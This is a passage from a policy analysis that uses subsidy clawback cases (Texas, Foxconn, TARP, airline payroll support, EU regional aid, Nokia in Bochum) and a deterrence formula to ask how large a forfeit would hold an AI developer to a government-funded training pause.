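The amendment for Comerica is harder to defend. The bank received $3.5 million for moving its headquarters to Dallas, and the amendment let it count up to 15 relocated executives, including the chief executive, as new jobs. Comerica reported 192 jobs against a target of 200, and the ledger shows no repayment.

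Companies also contested the release of 45 of these contracts, under a Texas Supreme Court ruling that lets them withhold records whose release would help competitors. Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to object than others, while those that had already paid a public clawback were, if anything, less likely to. The sample is small, and some objections may just reflect cautious lawyers. But the pattern is consistent with companies objecting to hide amendments that had not been publicized, since those whose failures were already on a government website had little left to hide.

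Officials have reason to prefer the quiet amendment too. The governor, lieutenant governor and speaker of the Texas House must all approve each award, and politicians like to announce new jobs. When the state claws money back, voters learn that a project those politicians announced has failed. LeRoy writes in The American Prospect that some officials are also so nervous about their state's reputation with business that they "find it hard to pull the trigger even when they should." A minister who had announced a partnership with a leading AI developer could be similarly reluctant to declare later that the developer had broken its promise to pause.

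### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017, Wisconsin promised the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn a package worth $4.5 billion for 13,000 jobs, one of the largest subsidy deals in American history. The economist Tim Bartik compared this to paying about 30 percent of Foxconn's payroll for 15 years, according to Axios' *When tax incentives for jobs go wrong* (2019).

Up to $2.85 billion of the package was state tax credits that Foxconn could collect only after it had hired and invested. By early 2019, the company was saying it would probably miss its job target. Governing called this public admission an anomaly, since most companies that fall short do so quietly. In October 2020, Wisconsin refused to pay credits for the previous year because Foxconn had hired too few people and was not building the giant display-panel factory described in its contract.

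Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a new contract in April 2021. Foxconn's commitment fell from 13,000 jobs to 1,454 and from $10 billion of investment to $672 million. The maximum credit fell to $80 million, which reduced the state's offer from about $219,000 per job to $55,000. This renegotiation protected taxpayers, unlike some of those in Texas, probably mainly because Wisconsin had not yet paid any of the credits, so Foxconn had to accept worse terms to get any.

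Local governments did not have the same protection. They had already committed hundreds of millions of dollars to land, roads and water supply for the site, because a factory needs these before it can hire anyone. Public compute for AI would fall between these two cases. A government has to build the data centre in advance, but it can decide each month who uses it, and if one developer loses access, others will want the machines.

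### 38 Studios in Rhode Island

Rhode Island had much less control over 38 Studios, a video-game company founded by the retired baseball pitcher Curt Schilling. In 2010, the state guaranteed $75 million of loans to bring the company from Massachusetts, which had rejected a similar deal, and Schilling promised 450 jobs. Two years later the company was bankrupt, and Rhode Island had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors, as The American Prospect recounts.

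A stricter jobs clawback would not have helped Rhode Island, because the company had no money to pay a larger claim. The state eventually recovered about $61 million, before legal costs, by suing and settling with others involved in the deal, including banks, lawyers and former executives.

A company usually misses its targets because business is bad, which is also when it is least able to repay. Evergreen Solar had received $21 million in direct grants from Massachusetts when it announced in 2011 that it would close its factory, blaming low-cost Chinese competitors. The state expected to recover only $3 million. A performance bond, under which an insurer or bank pays if the company defaults, can reduce this risk. Texas uses such bonds in a newer tax-break programme, although the Texas State Auditor's Office (2025) found that officials needed to verify them better.

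A young AI company that has spent its grant on computing time could, like 38 Studios, be unable to repay it. But a developer might also break a pause when business is going well, because its next model looks valuable. It could then repay so easily that the clawback would not deter it.

### Why some states got their money back

The largest recoveries have mostly come from big, solvent companies after events that nobody could dispute. New York City and Albuquerque both recovered money without having to argue about how to count jobs. Pfizer repaid New York City $24.7 million in 2010 after moving jobs to two other states, and Philips Semiconductor repaid Albuquerque $13 million when it closed a microchip plant there.

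Contract terms can still limit what a government recovers from a solvent company. Dell closed its computer factory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, five years after state and local officials offered it up to $280 million. The governor said "every red cent" of the incentive money had to come back. Dell returned about $26 million to local governments and repaid a $1.5 million state grant. It refused to return an estimated $6 million in state tax credits, which it had received under separate terms based on employment and output while the plant was open.

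A simple formula also helps. Maryland charged Under Armour, the sportswear company, $4,000 for each missing job under its $2 million award. The company was 344 jobs short in the final count, so it owed $1,376,000. It had already paid $1,264,000, and the state collected the remaining $112,000 (Maryland Department of Commerce, *Clawbacks*, 2026). Sinclair Broadcasting returned its whole $1.3 million award with interest, according to the same list. But Maryland waived a small claim against Choice Hotels on condition that the company completed a new deal with the state. The list is incomplete, since it has no separate entry for Under Armour's earlier payment.

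California checks results more thoroughly than most states, both before and after it gives money away. Under the California Competes programme, a company agrees to yearly milestones for jobs and investment over five years. If it misses them, it cannot claim that year's tax credit, though it can catch up later. The state tax board audits the company, and California can take credits back if the jobs disappear within three years after the contract ends. *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* (Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that California recaptured 37 percent of the credits it offered. That total includes credits companies had not claimed, so the figure is not the share of paid-out money that the state took back. The most common result for an individual company was no recapture.

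The programme worked despite its strict terms. California ranks applicants by the credit they request relative to the pay and investment they promise, and normally eliminates those above a cutoff. Nobody knows the cutoff in advance, so companies just on either side of it should be similar. Hyman and colleagues found that within three years, employment in California grew 11 to 32 percent more at companies on the eligible side than at those on the other side, with little sign that the eligible companies had cut jobs in other states to achieve this.

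That result is for the whole package of credits, milestones and audits, so it does not show how much the threat of recapture contributed. A 2017 study by Neumark and Grijalva comes closer to isolating that effect by comparing job-creation credits across states. It found that during recessions, credits with recapture provisions raised hiring more than those without, according to a review by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. States that write such provisions may also run their programmes better in other ways, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are.

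In California, a company that misses a milestone by a single job loses that year's credit, at least until it catches up. Hyman and colleagues suspect that some companies therefore agree only to targets they are sure to meet. An AI developer negotiating a pause clause would have the same incentive, and would probably ask for a trigger that it did not expect its models to reach during the contract.

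## Public aid that forbade conduct: bank rescues, airline support and European regional aid

Unlike most state job deals, a pause clause would forbid conduct. Governments have attached such bans to aid well outside the chip industry. The United States limited executive pay at the banks it rescued in 2008 and 2009, and in 2020 it barred airlines from laying off staff while it paid their wages. European governments bar companies that take regional aid from moving the subsidised investment elsewhere for several years. Some of these recipients badly wanted to do what was forbidden, so these cases test such bans better than the CHIPS ban has so far.

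| Aid | Forbidden conduct | Length | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, from 2008 | Most bonuses for top staff; higher dividends and share buybacks without consent | Pay: until the bank repaid. Dividends and buybacks: three years, or until it repaid | Treasury | No forced repayment of the aid |
| US airline payroll support, from 2020 | Involuntary layoffs, unpaid furloughs and pay cuts; dividends and buybacks | About six months at first, then extended; longer for dividends and buybacks | Treasury | Repayment |
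| EU regional aid: staying put | Moving the investment out of the region | Five years after completion, or three for smaller companies | The authority that gave the aid | Repayment with interest |
| EU regional aid: relocation | Moving the same activity to the subsidised site from another European country | From two years before the application to two years after completion | The authority that gave the aid | Repayment with interest |

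### How the banks got out

In October 2008, the US Treasury began buying preferred shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), as several of the country's largest financial companies were failing or close to it. By the end of 2009 it had invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP). Under the original terms, a bank generally could not repay the Treasury for three years unless it first sold a substantial amount of new stock to private investors.

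That restriction lasted less than four months. In February 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act provided that the Treasury, after consulting a bank's regulator, "shall permit" the bank to repay with no waiting period and with money from any source. It also tightened the pay limits. At the largest recipients, it barred bonuses for senior executives and at least the next 20 best-paid employees, apart from a limited amount of restricted stock. The Act therefore gave the banks with the most to lose from the new limits a legal right to escape them by repaying. That may have seemed fair, since Congress was changing the terms after the banks had signed.

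Nine of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, left the rescue program on 17 June 2009, repaying $66.7 billion. Regulators considered them stronger than the eight large banks that had to stay. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup repaid another $90 billion and left that December, and PNC left in February 2010.

Bank of America was especially eager to leave. In November 2009, the Federal Reserve told the remaining large banks that they could leave quickly if they issued $1 of new common stock for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America owed $45 billion, so it needed to issue $22.5 billion. In the next four weeks it submitted 11 proposals, all of which fell short. The regulators eventually relaxed the rule and let it leave after it had issued $19.3 billion, with other sources of capital making up some of the difference.

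Pay was one reason banks hurried to leave TARP. A Treasury official called the Special Master had authority over pay at Bank of America because the bank had received extra rescues, and one of its proposals depended on the Treasury ending that status. Its executives told SIGTARP that pay was only one of many factors. SIGTARP concluded that regulators gave way partly because banks wanted to escape both the pay limits and the stigma of being in TARP.

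Statistical evidence also supports this motive. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave in 2009. Early leavers were also larger and more profitable, with stronger capital and fewer troubled loans, and were more likely to have raised private capital. Ability to leave clearly mattered, since a weak bank could not leave even if its executives wanted to. The pay result appears alongside these other factors, so it probably doesn't just reflect big, healthy banks paying more, though a correlation can't establish the executives' motives.

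The government also wanted the banks to repay their aid, and the Treasury urged Wells Fargo to move faster. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner defended this as a way to make banks raise private capital early. A member of the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) complained that the Special Master lost his authority over pay at Citigroup while the government still held tens of billions of dollars of the bank's common stock. A funder that wants its money back and wants to declare the rescue a success will not try very hard to keep a pay limit in place.

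### Repayment as a way out of a condition

The departing banks ended the pay limits by returning the government's capital, not by breaching them. This cost a healthy bank little because it could replace the capital elsewhere. Berger and Roman (2013) found that TARP banks increased their market share and market power, and that these gains went primarily or entirely to the banks that repaid early. Those banks were stronger to begin with, so repaying may not have caused the gains.

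Suppose an AI developer has taken $500 million in public grants with a pause clause, and the clause is triggered. If the developer expects to earn an extra $2 billion by continuing to train, and the contract lets it repay at any time, it will return the $500 million and keep training without breaching the contract. The clause would then mainly restrain developers that could not afford to repay, which are unlikely to be at the frontier.

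Banning early repayment would have limited effect if the penalty for a breach is only the original award, as it roughly is under the CHIPS grant rules. A developer that breaks the clause would then pay about the same as one that buys its way out, and the breach would mostly hurt its reputation and its chance of getting further support. So the penalty has to exceed the award, or the developer has to stand to lose something it cannot replace with cash.

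Repayment did not free the banks completely. Future of Capitalism's *Banks Defer to Washington* (2009), a blog post quoting the Wall Street Journal, describes how U.S. Bancorp still asked the Federal Reserve before raising its dividend, and how Bank of America sought the Treasury's advice on a pay package for its next chief executive. Banks are permanently regulated, and their regulators can put pressure on them in many ways unrelated to a rescue. A developer that repaid its grant would be similarly cautious only if the government had some other power over it, such as a licence or a large contract.

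### Airlines that could not lay people off

The airlines could not end the layoff ban early by repaying their aid, because most of the aid was a grant and the ban expired on fixed dates. Congress created the Payroll Support Program in March 2020, after air travel collapsed, and later extended it twice. The three rounds paid out $59 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). American, Delta, United and Southwest together received $42.8 billion.

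An airline that took CARES Act payroll support could spend it only on wages, salaries and benefits, and could not force employees out, put them on unpaid furlough or cut their pay. The ban ran from the day the airline signed until 30 September 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Payroll Support to Air Carriers and Contractors*. A second round of aid came with a ban until the end of March 2021, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Breaking Down the $48 Billion of Airline Industry Payroll Support* (2020). A third round extended the ban to September 2021.

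The airlines shrank anyway. Passenger airlines had the equivalent of 456,000 full-time employees in January 2020 and 408,000 in June, when the first ban was in force. By December they had 377,000, a fall of 17 percent for the year. Much of this reduction was permitted because the ban covered only involuntary departures. About 50,000 people accepted early retirement or a voluntary separation package in 2020, and 100,000 took unpaid leave. Delta's workforce fell by 42 percent between January and May. Most of that drop must have been formally voluntary, although employees who expected to lose their jobs in October may have felt they had little choice about taking leave in May.

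The airlines' critics thought this defeated the purpose. Goldstein's *U.S. House Democrats Urge Audit Into Airlines' Use Of PSP Funds* reports that two House Democrats asked the Treasury's inspector general to find out whether the aid had paid for early retirements and staff cuts. When passengers returned and airlines were short of workers, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the companies to account for their staffing. TravelPulse's *Major US Airlines Being Asked Where Their Relief Money Went* reports that she wrote that, at worst, they had failed to meet the intent of the funding. But Congress could have required airlines to keep a minimum number of staff, and for the grants it chose to ban forced departures instead.

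The gap between the first two rounds of aid is the best evidence that the ban restrained airlines. The ban lapsed at the end of September, and Congress did not provide more money until 27 December. By November, American's workforce was 17 percent below its January level. The new law required airlines to recall furloughed workers, and American ended December only 7 percent below the January level. So American wanted fewer employees but kept more of them when the government paid it to.

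Some contractors, such as firms that handle baggage or cater flights, avoided the ban in a simpler way. It took effect only when a company signed its agreement, but the Treasury based the amount of support on the company's payroll before the pandemic. A contractor could therefore dismiss people before signing and still collect money for the larger workforce. Staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the Treasury had permitted this, and that its delays in paying led to more than 16,500 layoffs and furloughs at 15 companies. The subcommittee's Democratic leaders had a political interest in criticising the Trump administration, but the flaw is plain from the terms. At least one contractor, G2 Secure Staff, did not exploit it, according to FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid*.

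An AI developer that expected a pause clause could do much the same by finishing its largest training run before signing. The CHIPS programme partly addresses this by recording each factory's capacity in the required agreement, and a pause clause could similarly list the models a developer already has and the training runs under way.

The Treasury's monitoring relied heavily on the recipients. The consultancy Protiviti advised its clients that airlines had to submit quarterly reports on their headcount, pay and spending. The Treasury also accepted companies' certifications of the amounts they were due without independently checking them. GAO concluded in 2024 that the department had been slow to put a monitoring plan in place.

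By September 2024, the Treasury had reclaimed nearly $150 million in improper payments, or about 0.25 percent of what it had paid out. The Congressional Budget Office links these payments to ineligible expenses, unclear guidance on payroll taxes and confusion over the definition of executive compensation. The office does not mention recoveries for forbidden layoffs. That probably reflects good compliance by the big airlines more than poor detection, since a company cannot secretly lay off thousands of union members.

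Airlines made much less use of a separate loan programme. The Treasury agreed to lend air carriers and related businesses $21.2 billion, with similar restrictions on jobs, pay and dividends, but they drew only $1.9 billion. United could have borrowed up to $7.5 billion but took $520 million, which it repaid within about seven months. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the weak demand to the loans' strict terms and the grants already on offer. Airlines also raised more than $50 billion privately between March and September 2020. Frontier AI developers have had even better access to private money, so they might turn down support with a pause clause altogether.

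### The European rules on staying put

The European Union generally prohibits national subsidies that distort trade between its members, but it allows some, including aid for investment in poorer regions. A government can ask the European Commission to approve such aid under its *Guidelines on Regional State Aid* (2023). It can skip approval if the aid meets the standard conditions in the General Block Exemption Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2021).

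Under the block exemption, a company must keep the investment in the region for at least five years after completing it, or at least three years for small and medium-sized companies. It may replace outdated equipment during that time as long as the economic activity stays there.

A second condition restricts relocation, defined as moving the same or a similar activity to the subsidised site from another country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), with job losses at the old site. The company must confirm that it has not done this in the two years before applying, and promise not to do it until two years after the investment is complete. The definition excludes moves within one country. It also excludes moves to a site that receives no regional aid, so companies can still relocate if governments do not pay for it.

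If aid that needs the Commission's approval would cause a company to close an activity elsewhere in the area and move it to the subsidised region, the Commission is unlikely to accept that any benefit outweighs the harm.

If a company breaks a condition of the block exemption, its aid is no longer exempt and becomes unlawful unless the Commission approves it separately. The national authority then has to recover the aid. Interest runs from the day the company received the money, unlike under the CHIPS grant rules. The Commission has ten years to act.

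The Commission can also order a government to recover aid that the government would rather not reclaim. Neither the CHIPS programme nor most American states have an equivalent check on officials who are reluctant to enforce. An AI pause clause could likewise let a body that did not award the support order its repayment.

ClientEarth (2020), an environmental law group, called the relocation limits "particularly weak" in a response to a Commission consultation, because they carried no specific sanction such as recovery or suspension of the aid. This slightly overstates the problem, given the general power to recover unlawful aid. But relocation is hard to prove when a company can describe the new site as an expansion and the closure of the old one a year later as a response to falling demand.

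The block exemption expires at the end of December 2026, and the Commission consulted on a replacement between February and April. It planned to have the new version in place before the old one expired, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards* (2026). The new regulation was still a draft when The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe's innovation capacity* (2026) appeared on 28 October.

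### Nokia in Bochum

In 1998 and 1999, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave Nokia about €41 million to expand its mobile phone factory in Bochum. Nokia agreed to employ 2,860 people there. On 15 January 2008, it announced it would close the factory and move most of the production to Romania, where wages were about a tenth of Germany's. About 2,300 permanent employees and 1,000 temporary workers were to lose their jobs, although the factory was profitable.

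The state's premier, Jürgen Rüttgers, called Nokia a "locust" and promised to get the subsidies back. His own economics minister, Christa Thoben, immediately pointed out that Nokia's obligation to stay had ended in September 2006, as DW's *Subsidy Sharks?* (2008) reported. Nokia decided to build in Romania about six months after that date. German officials also asked whether EU funds had paid for the move, which Nokia denied. The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, saw little to criticise, since Nokia had once moved production from Finland to Germany.

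The state therefore needed another breach, and it claimed that Nokia had been 200 to 400 jobs short of the required 2,860 between 2002 and 2005. Nokia answered that its many temporary workers made up the difference, according to DW's *Subsidy Fraud?* (2008). In *Nokia subsidy statement to NRW Bank reaffirms company's view* (2008), Nokia wrote that the site had employed an annual average of about 3,200 people since 2001, including temporary workers. It added that it had reported its figures throughout and that neither the state nor its bank had raised any concern until January 2008.

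The state may have been right about the contract, which called for full staff members with benefits, according to DW's *Phone Bill Due* (2008). But it had received Nokia's reports for years and complained only when the company left, so the claim looked like a punishment for leaving, which the contract allowed. A government that funded an AI developer could weaken its position in the same way if it ignored small breaches for years and then relied on them in a dispute about a large one.

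On 11 March, the state formally demanded the €41 million plus about €19 million in interest. Nokia let the deadline pass, and the two sides kept talking (Stettes, 2008, *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum*). The €60 million was less than 1 percent of Nokia's €7.2 billion profit for the previous year, too little to have kept the factory open. In April, Nokia agreed to pay its Bochum workers €200 million, more than three times the state's demand.

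Nokia and the state ended the subsidy dispute in July with a joint fund called Growth for Bochum. Nokia contributed €20 million and the net proceeds from selling the factory site, the state added €20 million, and both declared the subsidy question closed. Separately, Nokia agreed to repay €1.3 million plus interest in connection with federal research grants, according to DW's *Phone Row* (2008).

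By June 2009 the fund had about €53 million for some 30 projects, according to *Nokia, the Federal State of North Rhine-Westphalia and the City of Bochum* (2009). If the state contributed no more than the €20 million it had promised, Nokia's share was about €33 million, a little over half of the original €60 million demand. Bochum benefited from the dispute, but the state did not recover the subsidy for its own budget and spent another €20 million to settle the claim.

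### Which bans held, and why

The ban on airline layoffs had the best compliance, and the clawback probably had little to do with it. The grants covered much of the cost of obeying by paying the wages of the people the airlines had to keep. The ban was short, and a mass layoff would have drawn wide press coverage. The airlines also hoped for more money. They received it twice, and only companies that had taken part in the second round could join the third. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, but American's cuts between rounds suggest that the payments mattered a great deal. Compliance with the ban on dividends and buybacks is weaker evidence, since an airline that was losing money had little to give its shareholders.

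The pay limits lasted as long as a bank needed the money. Once it could raise capital elsewhere, it could repay the aid and had a strong reason to do so. Nokia stayed in Bochum until its obligation expired, then left. It might have stayed that long anyway, since the factory was profitable. The public anger that harmed it so much came only after it had decided to leave.

A pause clause would lack most of the features that helped the airlines' ban work, since a pause has no fixed end and a breach might go undetected. A government could fairly easily copy one feature by paying for the developer's staff and idle computers during a pause, but this would not make up for the revenue and lead the developer gave up.

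One penalty in the bank rescue did change behaviour, and it did not involve repayment. A bank that missed six dividend payments to the Treasury had to accept directors appointed by the government. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a study of this rule, found a sharp break in the number of missed payments at five. Bank executives evidently cared about control of their boards, and the threshold was clear. But some of them also missed five payments, the most they could without triggering the penalty. An AI developer with a numerical trigger in its contract would probably do the same, and train its models to just below that number.

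## How large a forfeit must be to hold a company to a pause

A company that cares only about money will keep to a pause if it expects to lose more by breaking the pause than it would gain. As a formula, the condition is:

d × e × (δS + B) ≥ G

- d is the chance that the funder detects the breach.
- e is the chance that the funder enforces the penalty once it has detected the breach.
- S is the support the company would have to repay.
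- δ (delta) is a discount for late recovery, since a dollar repaid in two years costs the company less than a dollar repaid today.
- B is the future support the company would lose.
- G is what the company gains by continuing to train instead of pausing.

In an illustrative example with assumed values, a developer has received $2 billion in grants and expects another $1 billion. The funder has an 80 percent chance of detecting a breach and a 50 percent chance of then enforcing the penalty. Repayment of the grants is discounted by a factor of 0.9, roughly the effect of a two-year delay at 5 percent interest. The developer's expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.9 × $2 billion + $1 billion), or $1.12 billion.

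A 50 percent chance of enforcement is in line with Ohio's record. The state acted on only about half of the tax credits and loans that fell short, including just one of the 20 loans.

The gain from continuing is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If a pause cost a company of that size a tenth of two quarters' revenue, G would be $3.4 billion, about three times the expected loss. To close the gap through repayment alone, S would have to be about $8.3 billion, more than Intel's whole CHIPS award.

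The true share could be well above or below a tenth. The company could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so its revenue might barely change at first. If the pause cost only 2 percent of two quarters' revenue, an S of about $0.8 billion would be enough. But the company would still have to pay for most of its computers. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company could also lose customers for good if a rival released a better model during the pause. If the pause cost 25 percent of two quarters' revenue, S would have to be $22.5 billion.

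### Where the formula comes from

The formula adapts a standard model from the economics of crime. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and U the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, so the offence stops paying once pf is as large as the gain. The pause formula splits the chance of punishment into detection and enforcement, and splits the punishment into repayment and lost future support.

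How well a penalty deters depends partly on the offender's attitude to risk. If an offender is indifferent to risk, raising the chance of punishment by 10 percent deters as much as making the punishment 10 percent larger. Raising the chance is the more effective of the two for offenders who like risk, and the less effective for those who dislike it. Companies that have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on future demand for AI are probably not very averse to risk. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so threatening a larger forfeit than that adds no deterrence. Both points favour a moderate penalty that the company is fairly sure to pay over an enormous one that it will probably escape.

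*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) provides a precedent for the part of the formula about future support. It argues that a government can pay officials enough that they would not risk their jobs for a bribe, and recover some of the cost by charging them a fee when they take the job. Continuing public support could similarly give an AI developer something it wants to keep.

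The economist Oliver Williamson compared such stakes to the hostages rulers once exchanged to guarantee treaties. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea to business contracts, where a company can make its promise more believable by putting something valuable at risk. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) gives an example from franchising. A franchiser may own the land under a franchisee's shop and rent it to the franchisee on a short lease. If the franchisee lets quality slip, it can lose the lease and the money it put into the shop, which together may be worth more than it saved.

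*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) gives a simpler version of the condition. A hostage holds its owner to a promise if the owner values it more than what they would gain by breaking the promise. Raub's basic model assumes that anyone who breaks the promise always loses the hostage, so d and e are both 1. He also observes that real hostages tend to be small. For example, employers often make staff who leave early repay some of their training costs, but seldom all of them.

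### Detection and enforcement

The next table shows how large S would have to be if G is $3.4 billion, B is $1 billion and the discount is 0.9.

| Chance of detection | Chance of enforcement | Repayment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $2.7 billion |
| 80% | 100% | $3.6 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $6.4 billion |
| 80% | 50% | $8.3 billion |
| 40% | 50% | $17.8 billion |
| 80% | 5%, as with Ohio's loans | $93.3 billion |

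The formula multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of enforcement, so halving either one has the same effect. The government gains most by raising the lower one, which in the original example is enforcement. Each extra percentage point of enforcement adds about $22 million to the developer's expected loss, compared with $14 million for a point of detection. Certain enforcement would double the expected loss, while certain detection would raise it by a quarter.

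On these assumptions, a government should worry less about sensors in data centres than about who decides on the penalty and whether that person can be talked out of imposing it. The priorities would reverse if a developer could easily hide a training run on rented machines, because the chance of detecting a breach might then be lower than the chance of penalising a detected one.

Even with perfect monitoring and enforcement, the clause in the example would not deter the developer from breaking the pause, because the $2.8 billion it would lose is less than the $3.4 billion it would gain.

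In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can also deter them cheaply by catching very few and fining those few heavily. Catching people costs money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. By this reasoning, a government could do without inspectors and threaten an AI developer with a forfeit of $90 billion.

Employers could in principle deter theft and shirking by asking each worker for a bond, a deposit the worker loses if caught, but *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) found that they rarely do. In the paper's simplest model, an employer should spend nothing on monitoring and set the bond at least as large as the worker's gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. In practice, about 7 percent of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Supervisors also organise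 work, but companies paid for plenty of monitoring that had no other use, such as checking every expense claim.

### Why repayment alone is weak

A clawback that recovers only the subsidy is restitution, which returns the company roughly to where it would have been if it had never taken the money. A penalty takes more. Under the Department of Commerce's rule, a company that violates the CHIPS ban on expansion owes only restitution.

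Restitution can even leave a company better off if it owes no interest for the years before the demand, because the subsidy is then in effect an interest-free loan. Suppose a company receives $4.7 billion, the size of Samsung's award, and returns the same sum five years later. At 5 percent interest, the use of that money was worth about $1.3 billion, which the company keeps.

A chipmaker that had to repay its award would be worse off than the free-loan comparison suggests. CHIPS awards reimburse part of the cost of an American factory, so a company that built one mainly because of the subsidy would be left with a factory it might not otherwise have wanted. An AI developer is more likely to spend a grant on computing time it would have bought anyway, so the comparison is close to exact for the developer.

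Restitution deters breach somewhat, because a company that already has $2 billion would rather keep it, but it doesn't discourage companies from signing in bad faith. Suppose a developer takes the $2 billion planning to ignore any pause. If the trigger occurs, it expects to lose 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $2 billion, or $0.72 billion. On average, it ends up $1.28 billion ahead of a rival that honestly declined the grant, and further ahead if the trigger never occurs. To make this strategy unprofitable even when the trigger is certain, the government would have to demand about $5.6 billion for a breach, nearly three times the grant.

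Charging interest from the day of payment, as the EU does with unlawful aid, would be an improvement because it would end the free loan, but it would not fix the larger problem. If interest exactly cancelled the discount for late recovery, the expected loss in the original example would rise only from $1.12 billion to $1.2 billion.

### The trouble with larger penalties

The natural solution is to demand a forfeit larger than the subsidy. Dickens and colleagues examined why employers do not require larger bonds, and several of their explanations would also apply to a government.

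One obstacle to a large forfeit is that American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that sets damages well above the loss from the breach. An AI developer that trained through a pause without causing visible harm would argue that the government had lost nothing. The government could answer that it had paid to avoid a risk and the developer took the risk anyway, but it would be unwise to rely on a court to agree when $8 billion is at stake. A fine set by statute would probably be safer than a penalty set only by contract.

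The holder of a large bond may also misuse it. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a financial reason to accuse an honest worker of shirking. Dickens and colleagues point out that giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't fully solve this, because the employer can still threaten to declare the bond forfeited unless the worker accepts lower pay. A government that could take billions of dollars from an AI developer might similarly use the threat in an unrelated dispute.

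Williamson suggests one way to reduce the government's temptation to collect a forfeit without good reason. A king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should offer the ugly one, because the holder will be less inclined to find an excuse to keep her. Similarly, the best forfeit is valuable to the company but of little use to the government. Cash is equally useful to both. Exclusion from a public programme is somewhat better, since the government collects no money by imposing it.

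People are also reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this matters more than the other limits on bonds, and Becker mentions that juries may similarly refuse to convict when the sentence is harsh. If so, the chance of enforcement falls as the penalty rises. Suppose the government raises the repayment, S, from $2 billion to $8.3 billion, and the chance that officials will enforce it drops from 50 to 20 percent. The expected loss rises by only about a fifth, from $1.12 billion to $1.36 billion, even though the repayment has more than quadrupled. A company with more at stake will also spend more on lawyers, which delays recovery and lowers its value further.

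### Which companies would sign

A company can also refuse the money, and a larger forfeit makes refusal more likely. Suppose the government offers $1 billion grants with a forfeit so large that anyone who signs will obey. Two developers each see a 50% chance that the trigger will occur during the contract. A cautious developer that would lose $1 billion by pausing expects the clause to cost it $500 million, which is less than the grant, so it accepts. A faster-moving developer that would lose $3.4 billion expects a cost of $1.7 billion and refuses.

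The developer most inclined to race is therefore the first to turn down the contract. If the government weakens the penalty to plain repayment, that developer will take the grant and then train through the pause. No forfeit will make it both sign and stop. To get both, the government has to offer support worth at least $1.7 billion to the developer, or offer the contract while the trigger still seems unlikely. If the developer put the chance of a trigger at one in four, its expected cost would be $850 million and it would accept the $1 billion grant.

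This is a good argument for signing contracts early, but early contracts have their own selection problem. Companies that expect never to reach the trigger will be the most willing to sign, and they may know things about their models that the government does not, so some signatories will have promised very little.

A high forfeit does offer useful evidence about the companies that accept it. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase gives the employee a reason to stay, because moving again would be expensive. It also suggests to the employer that the employee isn't expecting another offer. A developer that accepted a penalty of several times its grant would give similar evidence that it meant to comply.

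Refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest company might fear being wrongly found in breach. If the forfeit is $8.5 billion and the chance of a mistake is 2 percent, the company's expected loss from mistakes is $170 million. A credible appeal process would reduce that loss without reducing the penalty for a real breach.

### How leverage falls as the money goes out

The formula uses the same chance of enforcement for money already paid and support still to come, although a holdback is easier to enforce than a clawback. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of withholding the next payment after detecting a breach, but still a 50 percent chance of recovering past payments. The next table applies these figures to a $3 billion award, again with an 80 percent chance of detection and a discount of 0.9 on recovered money.

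| Already paid | Still to come | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 billion | $2.16 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.62 billion |
| $3 billion | Nothing | $1.08 billion |

The government's leverage halves between the first payment and the last, although the contract stays the same. Intel's share deal compressed this decline into one day. Under the table's assumptions, Intel's expected loss from breaking a condition of its award fell from about $4.9 billion to $2.8 billion when the Commerce Department paid the remaining $5.7 billion.

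Withholding may also be safer in court. According to Dickens and colleagues, American courts do not usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even when the worker loses more than the employer did, because an employer may legitimately stop dealing with someone it no longer trusts. A government could make a similar argument for ending a developer's access to public computers, if the contract allowed it to end that access.

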